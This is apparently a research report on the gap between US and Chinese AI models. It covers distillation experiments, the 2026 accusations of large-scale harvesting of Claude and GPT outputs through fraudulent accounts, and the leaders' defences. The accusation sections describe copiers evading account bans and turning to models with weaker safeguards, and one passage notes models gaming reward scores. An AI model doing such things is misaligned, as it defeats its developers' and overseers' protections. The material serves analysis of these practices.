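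| Lag | Combined yearly factor, tenfold gap | Of which g | Combined yearly factor, threefold gap | Of which g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks) | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 730 | 146 |
| 4 months (Epoch AI's average) | 1,000 | 200 | 27 | 5.4 |
| 6.5 months (Epoch AI, cybersecurity) | 70 | 14 | 7.6 | 1.5 |
| 8 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI's tests) | 32 | 6.3 | 5.2 | 1.0 |

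The estimates of g covered earlier run from about 2.5 to 20, with MIRI's interval reaching 200. A four-month lag across a tenfold gap requires g to be at the very top of that interval, while an eight-month lag requires only 6.3, well within the usual estimates. Ordinary progress could therefore account for all of the followers' performance if CAISI's eight-month lag is the better guide, but something else must be helping them if Epoch AI's four-month average is.

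The real gap may be smaller than tenfold. With fivefold growth and Ho's estimate of 10 for g, a four-month lag implies a 3.7-fold gap. The other central estimates give gaps of 2.4 to 4.6. The effective gap might be this small if followers use compute more efficiently than leaders or rent more of it than outsiders have counted. Leaders also train some of their released models with much less compute than they could have used, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

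Copying could also explain the difference. Ho guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows the gap several-fold, but less than tenfold. If it cut the compute a follower needed by two thirds, a tenfold gap would shrink to about 3.3-fold, close to what the four-month lag implies. An equal saving from any other source would fit just as well, so this doesn't show that copying is the cause.

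The benchmarks are a third possible source of error. The two rows for DeepSeek V4 Pro assume the same compute gap, but the choice of tests changes the combined factor from a million to 32. A factor of a million is implausible, and such a short lag across such a wide compute gap is a reason to doubt that the tests behind it measured general ability.

Estimates for particular models are a more direct check, because they don't depend on the follower's growth rate when the compute behind both models is known. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index 173 days later, with an eleventh of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed to match a given capability would fall about 170-fold a year. DeepSeek's updated R1, released in May 2025, matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet after 93 days with about an eighth of the compute, which implies a fall of almost 4,000-fold a year. As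 with Grok 3 in MIRI's data, such a figure mostly reflects a difference between two developers rather than three months of progress by the whole industry. That difference can close a gap once, but it can't keep shortening the lag every year.

### What a lag can't show

A short lag doesn't prove that a fall in the compute needed caused it, because followers' compute has grown too. The formula uses only the product of g and b, so a combined yearly factor of 27 could come from a 27-fold fall in the compute needed, 27-fold growth in the follower's compute, or any mixture of the two. With a tenfold gap and fivefold yearly growth, the formula gives a lag of 17 months even if the compute needed never falls. A fall in the compute needed, or help from the leader, has to explain only the difference between 17 months and the measured lag.

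The available estimates suggest that larger training runs explain little of the progress of Chinese open-weight models in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations, DeepSeek-V3.2 took 4.2 × 10²⁴ in December, and Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ the following January. Alibaba may have used 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Qwen3-Max, but it scored below Kimi K2.5. The compute used for experiments is harder for outsiders to estimate. If Ho is right that the overall gap held steady while the leaders expanded, the followers' total compute must have grown quickly, and much of it went into finding the methods and preparing the data that made those modest training runs so productive.

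Models that run on consumer graphics cards are better evidence that running a given capability takes less compute over time, because the cards' memory and speed improve slowly. A small model may have had a very long training run or learned from a much larger model, so these models are not good evidence about training compute.

A lag also doesn't show what followers could do alone. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* that the useful question is how the gap between America and China would change if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into those built with domestic compute, talent and data, and those that depend on American technology, including smuggled chips, espionage and training on American models' outputs. Two followers could each be four months behind, one through its own research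 and the other mainly by copying. In Gan's model, the one that copies would take much longer to catch a leader that stopped.

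## What experiments show about distillation

Distillation may explain how followers stay close to leaders that have ten times their compute. Researchers can test this by training a model with and without a stronger model's help and comparing the results.

### How one model learns from another

The stronger model is the teacher and the model in training is the student. A developer first chooses prompts, often mathematics or programming problems whose answers a computer can check. The developer gives the teacher each prompt and saves the reply. A reasoning model's reply may include a trace, the text it wrote while working towards the answer. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) describe the usual next steps in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*. The developer discards replies with wrong answers and trains the student on the rest as it would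 on any other text. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, so that the student also learns from its own attempts.

The original method, from 2015, gives the student more information. At each position in the text, the teacher assigns a probability p(a) to every possible next token a, and the student learns to match all of them. If q(a) is the student's probability and x is the token that actually appears, the two methods minimise different losses:

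Text only: −ln q(x)

Probabilities: −Σ p(a) ln q(a), summed over all possible tokens

Suppose a teacher model assigns a 60% probability to "infection" as the next word and 30% to "inflammation", and then outputs "infection". The text contains only "infection", but a student model trained on the probabilities also gets the information that "inflammation" was a reasonable alternative.

A follower that copies a rival usually has only the text the rival's model produces. Companies often keep the probabilities private, and different companies' models split text into different tokens, which makes their probabilities hard to compare. The newsletter Ahead of AI describes training on text as "not distillation in the traditional sense", but most people now use the word for both methods.

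### What reasoning traces changed

Early attempts to copy commercial models were disappointing. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) reports on training open models on ChatGPT's answers. The models picked up ChatGPT's style well enough to impress human raters, but they improved little on tasks that the training examples didn't cover. Other researchers were already training small models on worked solutions that year, mostly for one task at a time. Reasoning models later provided much richer training material in long traces that show the model trying an approach, checking it and correcting its mistakes.

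Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of such traces in *DeepSeek-R1*. They trained six smaller open models on 800,000 samples prepared with R1, and used no reinforcement learning on the students. Epoch AI puts the samples at about 4 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the text Alibaba originally used to train Qwen2.5. The table gives the results for the four Qwen2.5 students and some other models for comparison. MATH and AIME both consist of competition mathematics problems, but those in MATH are much easier.

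| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student with 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student with 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
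| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0% | 78.3% | 65.0% |

The clearest comparison is between the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B, one distilled from R1 and the other trained without a teacher. The second version went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems, but scored far lower on AIME. Guo and colleagues concluded that small models relying on reinforcement learning need enormous computing power and may still not match distilled ones.

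Reinforcement learning can produce some of this ability without traces to copy. The same team applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released before OpenAI's first reasoning model existed, so Qwen's training text couldn't have contained that model's reasoning. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2-Math-7B scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. The 7-billion-parameter student that learned from R1 scored 55.5%, although it started from a newer model.

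### Why MATH and GPQA imply such different savings

Epoch AI estimated that these students saved several-fold in pre-training compute on GPQA Diamond and "multiple orders of magnitude", or at least a hundredfold, on MATH. This may be because the student with 1.5 billion parameters already beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on MATH, whereas the only student to match Claude on GPQA Diamond had 70 billion parameters and was built on Meta's Llama.

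Part of the explanation is that the tests require different things. A trace can show a complete method for solving an equation, and the student can reuse that method on other problems. GPQA also requires extensive knowledge of physics, chemistry and biology, and 800,000 examples can cover only a little of it. The smallest student scored 33.8% on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would score 25%.

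The choice of starting models also inflates the saving on MATH. Guo and colleagues built the two smallest students on versions of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, so their scores are not due to R1 alone.

MATH is also too easy to separate strong models. The smallest Qwen student scored 10 points lower than the largest on MATH but 44 points lower on AIME. Small students therefore do lose mathematical ability, and a saving measured on MATH is a poor guide to what it takes to match a leader on harder problems.

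DeepSeek trained these students on text, although Epoch AI's essay says they learned from R1's probabilities. That makes the results more relevant to a follower that can see only the text output of a rival's model.

### Learning from commercial models

*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether commercial models make good teachers. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, on traces from three commercial models. GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems.

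| What the student learned from | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1% | 1% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3% | 11% |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 52% | 12% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 55% | 15% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 16% |
| Traces from an open model with 7 billion parameters | 57% | 15% |

On GSM8K, almost all the gain came from training on the reasoning traces. On MATH, the student scored 11% after training on final answers alone, and adding the traces raised that by one to five points. The starting scores are so low that the untrained model may have failed to give answers in the expected form, in which case some of the gain came from learning the format.

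A model of this size may be able to learn mathematics despite the small gain on MATH. DeepSeek's smallest student was half as large and scored 84% on a selection of MATH problems. It started from a base model specialised for mathematics and learned from 800,000 examples, while Allouah and colleagues had about 5,000 training problems for each test.

The open teacher in the last row, one of DeepSeek's freely downloadable R1 students, taught about as well as the commercial models. In this experiment, the student and the small number of examples seem to have limited the result more than the teacher's quality. Companies have tried to make copying harder by showing customers only a summary of a model's reasoning. Allouah and colleagues found that the student learned less from summaries than from full traces, but still learned a fair amount.

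A student model that is already capable has much less to gain from distillation. Kajitsuka and colleagues took six Qwen2.5 models that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions and trained them further on other models' solutions to mathematics problems. Their scores fell in most cases. The researchers then picked 15 tasks on which the teachers, on average, beat the students by more than 30 percentage points. Distillation helped consistently on 10 or 11 of these tasks, depending on which teachers they compared.

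The model of a company a few months behind the frontier is more like those capable students than like an untrained Llama. The company would probably gain most from copying skills its model lacks entirely, such as reasoning in early 2025, and much less from copying what its model already does fairly well.

### How much compute distillation saves

Epoch AI guessed that distillation gives a several-fold saving, probably less than tenfold. Because the saving varies so much between tests, it based this guess on models that kept about 95% of their performance across a broad range of subjects. It called the evidence patchy.

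*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model came close to the performance of Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B after training on about a sixth as many tokens. Since the two models are the same size, the rule of six operations per parameter per token implies that the Olmo model took about a sixth as much compute to train.

Distillation can't account for all of that saving. The Olmo team also selected its training text carefully, trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and used reinforcement learning. Epoch AI therefore treats sixfold as an upper limit on the saving from distillation in this case.

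Olmo also did not fully match its rival. Epoch AI says it outperformed the best open models of its size on multiple benchmarks, but Ettinger and colleagues claim only to have narrowed the gap. Their later version, Olmo 3.1, beat Qwen 3 32B on 7 of 16 tests. It scored 96.2% on MATH to Qwen's 95.4%, but 57.5% on GPQA to Qwen's 67.3%.

Epoch AI's other evidence comes from OpenAI's "mini" models, which it thinks were distilled from larger ones. Judging by how fast they run, they plausibly have several times fewer parameters. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But speed is an indirect guide to size, and the mini models do considerably worse on some benchmarks. OpenAI can also use its own models' probabilities and unpublished reasoning, so a rival without access to these may save less compute through distillation.

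Whether distillation saves compute depends on whether the teacher's training is counted. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, using the teachers' probabilities to train the students. When they counted the compute used to train the teacher, distilling a single student always gave a worse result than spending the same total on ordinary training. Distillation was more efficient only if the teacher already existed or had other uses, and only up to a certain amount of compute, which was higher for larger students. With enough compute or text, ordinary training always did as well.

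The findings of Busbridge and colleagues favour a follower, because the leader has already paid to train the teacher. But they also imply that distillation saves less for a follower that can afford a very long training run. The models in the study learned to predict web text, so the thresholds may not apply to reasoning traces.

The catch-up formula gave a wait of about 10 months for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, assuming fivefold yearly growth in compute and threefold yearly gains from better methods. A threefold saving from distillation reduces that to about 5 months, and a sixfold saving to just over 2. A tenfold saving would remove the lag, apart from the time needed to collect the data and train the model. Epoch AI is uncertain about the exact saving, and the savings it considers possible therefore imply lags across most of the range that researchers have measured.

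### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

Busbridge and colleagues found that improving the teacher helped the student up to a point, but improving it further made the student worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. One explanation is that the student can no longer imitate the teacher.

*Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, 2026) provides an extreme example. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempt and the teacher scores each token by the probability it assigns to that token. Ma used this method to train a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on hard programming problems. The student's average score before training was 7.1 out of 100.

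For one teacher, Ma used a copy of the student that reinforcement learning had improved to a score of 14.7. Distilling from this teacher raised the student to 13.6 on average, about 85% of the gain the teacher had made. Building the teacher took an estimated 1,243 GPU-hours, while distilling from it took about 57, a 22-fold difference.

Two much stronger teachers, which scored 30 and 35, lowered the student's score to between 3 and 4. They assigned lower probability to the student's reasoning throughout, and the student soon stopped reasoning at length. Ma then trained the student on 1,110 worked solutions from the strongest teacher before that teacher scored its attempts. Three students trained this way averaged 7.7, barely above their starting score.

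The 22-fold saving is therefore a best case that a follower can't count on. A rival's model probably reasons less like the follower's model than an improved copy of it would, and the method also needs the teacher's probabilities. The experiment covers one student and a limited set of training recipes, so it doesn't prove that distant teachers always fail. When Kajitsuka and colleagues trained students on text, they found that the capacity gap appeared on some tasks but not others, and a much stronger teacher was usually the better choice.

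### What the student doesn't learn

The size of the student model is one limit on distillation. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of abilities. This limit matters less to companies like Moonshot or DeepSeek, whose models are very large, than to someone who wants frontier performance on a laptop.

Distillation reduces factual knowledge more than reasoning ability. In results collected by Guo and colleagues, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 90.0% on MATH and the full o1 scored 96.4%. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, o1-mini scored 7% and o1 scored 47%. Whether or not OpenAI distilled o1-mini from a larger model, the comparison shows that a small model can nearly match a large one on a mathematics benchmark while having far less factual knowledge.

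Distilled models may also be tuned too closely to particular tests. The developer chooses the prompts, so the student improves most on the kinds of problem they include. If those problems resemble a popular benchmark, the student's score on it will overstate how well the student does on everything else. This may be one reason why measured lags have been longer on private tests than on public ones.

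A student trained on copied text also gets little practice in recovering from its own mistakes. It learns from situations the teacher reached, so it may have no example to follow after an error the teacher wouldn't have made. This matters most for agents, whose tasks can take hundreds of steps. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on Olmo 3, argues that strong reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. Epoch AI agrees, and expects followers to need their own training environments (collections of tasks with automatic scoring) and the compute to run them.

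The Olmo team's results support this view. Its reasoning model improved at each of three stages: training on worked traces, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning helped more after the second stage than directly after the first. Copying gave the model a good start, but the team still had to do the rest of the training itself.

### Can a student pass its teacher?

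If a student can only approach its teacher, distillation can shorten a leader's advantage but never reverse it. Results from pure imitation suggest that students do face this limit. In the formula that Busbridge and colleagues fitted, a student with unlimited size and data reaches exactly the teacher's loss. None of the six students distilled from R1 matched it on any test that DeepSeek reported.

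However, some of the students Busbridge and colleagues trained outperformed their teachers, which can happen when a capable student learns from a weaker model. A follower with a strong base model could use a rival's traces in this way if the rival were ahead only in the later stages of training.

Selecting the teacher's best work also helps. R1 solved 79.8% of AIME problems on a typical attempt, but solved 90% at least once in 64 attempts. A follower that keeps only the correct solutions trains its student on better work than R1 usually produces. The student could in principle beat R1's usual score, though it would have no correct solutions to learn from for problems that R1 never solves.

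To go further, the student has to learn from something other than the teacher, and reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate. In the Olmo team's tests, Olmo 3.1, which had all three stages of training, scored 80.6% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, which had only copied its teacher, scored 70.3%. The two models started from different base models and learned from different data, so reinforcement learning may explain only part of the difference. On GPQA, DeepSeek's student scored higher, with 61.8% against 57.5%.

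Ma had less success combining distillation with reinforcement learning. Ma took the best student distilled from the strongest teacher and trained it further with rewards for working programs. Its score rose from 8.9 to 9.2, then fell to 8.8, still far below the teacher's 35. Reinforcement learning on the original model, without distillation, reached 13.5, although it used more training than the combined run. Distilling from a poorly matched teacher can apparently leave a follower worse off than not distilling.

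Guo and colleagues concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond existing abilities may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Both of these take a lot of compute, and the leader has more of it. Epoch AI points out that a follower is in a better position to overtake the leader if it has already got just behind the frontier by copying. To overtake, it would still need either as much compute as the leader or a better idea. Epoch AI thinks original ideas that can make up for a tenfold gap in compute are rare. The one possible example it gives is the reasoning model, which OpenAI invented.

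## What the reported distillation campaigns show

Experiments suggest that copying a stronger model can cut the compute a follower needs, perhaps several-fold. During 2026, American companies and government agencies accused Chinese developers of copying on an industrial scale. They have good evidence that the copying happened, but much weaker evidence of how much the followers gained.

### The accusations

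The first reports came from OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges (requests and the model's replies) with its Claude models. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It linked the accounts to the three companies through technical records, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff.

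The requests focused on programming, tool use and other agentic work. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and such grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

The Standard (2026) reports that Anthropic wrote to two senators about Alibaba on 10 June, describing 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. In July, the White House technology official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026).

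The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made the broadest charge in a joint advisory on 8 September. They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' AI development.

The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese developers and gave much larger counts than before.

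| Developer | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
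| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | |
| SenseTime | not named | no count | |

The figure of 151 million for Alibaba overlaps with the 28.8 million in the June letter, so the two can't be added.

In November, Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) provided evidence from the Chinese side, drawn from more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described taking about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them, and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Alibaba researchers wrote in 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in other languages for smaller Qwen models. Both groups published their work openly, and it was far smaller in scale than the campaigns Anthropic describes. Chinese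 government documents encourage distillation to make AI cheap enough for factories, but don't tell companies to distil American models.

### China's reply, and borrowing in the other direction

Alibaba did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the June letter or, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), on the September findings. China's Ministry of Commerce responded on behalf of the industry after the accusation about Kimi K3. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the ministry said the charges lacked any actual evidence and pointed out that Chinese models appear very soon after American ones and that some lead the world. The short interval is weak evidence against copying, because copying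 would also shorten it.

Chinese officials seem to have been more flexible in private. According to a US official quoted by Reuters, they defended distillation as a standard technique at talks in Chengdu in July, but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft. They made no concrete commitments.

The ministry also said that many American companies distil Chinese models, and at least one has. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, an American developer, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model. The programming company Cursor used Kimi to help build its coding agent, Composer 2, and the delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi K2.6 for some of its simpler work. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes several such products.

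Moonshot publishes its models' weights for others to use, while Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models. Both kinds of borrowing can still help followers catch up with a leader. If a Chinese developer trains a model on Claude's outputs and publishes its weights, American followers can build on that model without querying Claude themselves.

### What the counts can and can't show

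The accusers have something to gain. Anthropic argued in February that rapid Chinese progress doesn't show export controls to be failing, because the progress depends in significant part on American models and because copying at scale takes advanced chips. In a June letter, it asked Congress to limit China's access to American computing power and to clarify antitrust rules so that AI companies could share information about distillation, according to RANE's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of More Distillation Attacks* (2026). But the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asks how well it can defend its position. Admitting that rivals can copy its product is unlikely to help its share price, so Anthropic's interests don't all favour exaggeration.

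Nobody outside Anthropic has verified the counts. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from SCSP, an American think tank that is itself worried about the campaigns, labels them provider-reported allegations. Anthropic says other companies in some cases saw the same actors on their own platforms, which is some corroboration.

The dates in the agencies' advisory can't be right. It lists models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. R1 came out in January 2025, before either model. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3.

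Even an accurate count of exchanges would not measure how much training material a developer obtained. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own models' work. Moonshot kept at least some of these exchanges for training, but the total includes all of them. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Agentic work also inflates the totals. If one programming task takes a hundred requests, 151 million exchanges amount to about 1.5 million tasks.

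Alibaba also used Claude as a research assistant to help build environments for reinforcement learning and study model designs. This use isn't distillation, but it may have helped Alibaba as much as the copied answers did.

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the Olmo 3 researcher Nathan Lambert estimated how much text the February figures represent. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot together. The worked examples used to train Olmo 3 came to about 20 billion tokens. Lambert thought ten times that amount would be reasonable, so the copied text could have meaningfully improved the two companies' models.

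On the same assumption, Alibaba's exchanges total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, or 75 to 190 times the Olmo set. Alibaba can hardly have needed that many worked examples. DeepSeek's experiment with R1 produced large gains in mathematics from 800,000 examples. At its peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, Alibaba could have collected that many in under seven hours. Beyond some point, the benefit depends very little on the number of exchanges and more on what the student model can already do and which answers the developer keeps.

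Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It gives no figures for those gains.

### Is copying the core of the strategy?

According to Reuters, a US official said Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

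The timing doesn't fit the official view especially well. SCSP puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's index at about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. The earliest campaigns the agencies can confirm date from late 2024. Much of the narrowing therefore came before the known copying, and the gap then grew while the copying continued. Earlier copying may have gone unnoticed, and the gap might have grown faster without distillation. SCSP cautions that benchmark scores can't separate Chinese developers' own progress from gains due to distillation.

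Lambert concluded in February that distillation was not a crucial factor in these companies' post-training, and he called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. That judgement needs revising, because Anthropic later counted 80 times as many exchanges from DeepSeek in two weeks.

Lambert's broader argument doesn't depend on the counts. A developer mainly uses copied answers early in post-training, to get a model started on a kind of problem. Lambert explains in *How distillation is used today* that a long process follows, with more data filtering and a great deal of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning accounts for a growing share of the final performance, and it requires the model to learn mostly from its own attempts. Lambert therefore thinks distillation is becoming less important. He also points out that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher, so a follower may not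 need the frontier model at all.

Beren goes further in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026). He argues that copying a rival's reasoning is convenient but not necessary, because DeepSeek showed in its original R1 work that reinforcement learning can produce reasoning without any examples. The hard parts are building varied tasks, scoring answers reliably and preventing the model from gaming the scores, and a developer can't get these from a rival's answers. American companies pay experts to write out solutions. Chinese companies could do the same, but they copy because it is cheaper and easier.

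Both writers have interests too, since Lambert builds open models and Beren's company, Zyphra, distils from other companies' models. Even if Chinese companies could manage without copying, as Beren claims, it's unclear how long it would take them. In DeepSeek's own experiments, a 32-billion-parameter model learned far more from R1's traces than from reinforcement learning alone. Beren is right that copied answers don't supply training tasks, but Anthropic found Z.ai using Claude to write tasks and solutions and to judge outputs.

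The sharpest dispute is over Kimi K3, which the agencies say Moonshot trained using significant data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, only 37 days before Moonshot released K3, and disabled access to it worldwide after the US government restricted it on 12 June. For this reason, Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. According to Anthropic's September report, most of the customer requests that Moonshot passed on went to Opus, an older family of Claude models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was by Z.ai. A large contribution from Fable therefore looks unlikely, though Moonshot could have added some of Fable's answers late in K3's training.

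K3 may still have gained a good deal from distilling older models. In *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged it "somewhat distilled" and thought its post-training was closer to the frontier than its pre-training. Either distillation or good reinforcement learning would produce that pattern.

Companies probably differ in how much they rely on copying. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* predicts that losing access would be "a temporary setback for some labs", worst for independent developers and milder for large technology companies with their own data. The reported delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which unnamed sources blamed partly on American models becoming harder to copy, fits that prediction. But Alibaba, one of the largest technology companies in China, ran the biggest campaign, so the scale of a company's copying evidently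 doesn't show how badly it needs to copy.

On balance, "critical core" overstates the role of copying. Copying probably helps most when a leader is the first to do a new kind of task and followers have no good examples of their own. Lambert's example is a physics research benchmark on which American models are far ahead. Copying could shorten a follower's lag by months in such cases, but it might save very little time on skills the follower already has.

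### What leaders can do, and what it costs

The surest defence against distillation is to keep the best model private. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software. Its stated reason was the model's hacking ability, not the risk of copying (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). By September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5, which was also closed to the general public.

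The cost is lost sales, and it is unclear how much Anthropic lost. About two months passed before it offered a model of the same class, Fable 5, to everyone. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualized revenue at more than $65 billion in August. At that rate, if a new model would have raised sales by 10%, each month of delay would cost about $540 million. The 10% is only an illustration, and Anthropic's revenue was probably lower in the spring. A company short of chips would also lose less, because it could use them to serve its other models.

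Withholding a model doesn't prevent followers from matching it. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 in AISI's cybersecurity tests after only four months, although Moonshot had no known access to Mythos 5. But Moonshot could have learned from Fable 5, a closely related model that Anthropic sells, and Anthropic's research suggests that copied reasoning can improve hacking skills even when the copied text contains little about hacking. Selling a model closely related to a private one removes part of the protection that comes from keeping it private.

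A second defence is to hide the model's reasoning. Claude now shows a summary, and OpenAI and Google also keep their models' full traces from customers. This probably costs little revenue while the main American competitors do the same, but it makes it harder for customers to check how the model reached an answer. It also makes some honest work more awkward. With Fable 5.1, for example, Anthropic stopped new users of its programming interface from changing earlier instructions and messages in a conversation that Claude has already reasoned about. The protection is partial, since student models in the experiments by Allouah and colleagues still learned a fair amount from summaries.

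Leaders can also restrict who can buy access to their models. Anthropic gives up the Chinese market, bans accounts it links to distillation and asks some customers to prove their identity. With every check it loses some legitimate customers, and the campaigns continued despite the bans. The agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, which would harm honest customers who were wrongly suspected.

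A stricter version would offer the best models only inside the leader's own products, but the leader would then lose the companies that build software on its models. Lambert doubts that any leading developer would risk this, and he thinks restricting chip sales would do far more than trying to stop distillation.

One company's defences can also lead copiers to turn to another company's models. Z.ai tried to collect Fable's cybersecurity skills and gave up because Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then turned to Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. The first company to tighten its defences is therefore the only one to lose customers over it, while followers keep learning from its rivals. This gives Anthropic a practical reason to want to share information with competitors, apart from any wish for protection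 from Chinese ones.

### If the leaders slowed down

In December 2026, tilmanr and Schaeffer asked how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. The answer depends on whether those companies' followers would slow down too.

Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much this matters for a follower that starts six months behind. In one version, diffusion from the leader supplies 80% of the follower's progress, as Gan's assumptions imply, and in the other, the follower's own research supplies all of it. The table shows the gap after one year, in months of progress at the leader's original pace.

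| What the leader does | Gap with a dependent follower | Gap with an independent follower |
|---|---|---|
| Continues at the same pace | 6 months | 6 months |
| Continues and halves the rate of diffusion | 9.3 months | 6 months |
| Slows to half its pace | 3 months | none |
| Slows to half its pace and halves the rate of diffusion | 5.2 months | none |
| Stops | almost none | none |

A leader that could halve diffusion could also halve its own pace for a year and lose less than a month of its lead over a follower that depends on it. The same slowdown would eliminate its whole lead over an independent follower.

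These results come from assumed numbers, and real followers lie somewhere between the two columns. Halving diffusion would take more than blocking distillation, because followers also learn from published papers, released weights and the leader's former employees. A follower's own research wouldn't stay constant either. If Beren is right, a developer that lost access to Claude would start paying experts to write examples and would become more independent within a year or two.

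If copying is the core of Chinese AI development, Chinese companies would struggle to go far beyond the frontier after an American slowdown, which weakens the case against slowing down. If Lambert and Beren are right that Chinese companies mostly do their own work, cutting off their access to American models would gain little time, and an American slowdown would shrink the lead more.

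## The economics of following

A leader has to pay to find out what works as well as to build the model, and many of its ideas fail. A follower starts out knowing that the result is possible, which may persuade it to make a serious attempt. It can read what others have published, hire people who know the methods and skip approaches that rivals have abandoned. These benefits, which economists call spillovers, could be worth a lot, since Epoch AI considers research costs the main reason AI companies aren't yet profitable.

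### How fast others reproduce a breakthrough

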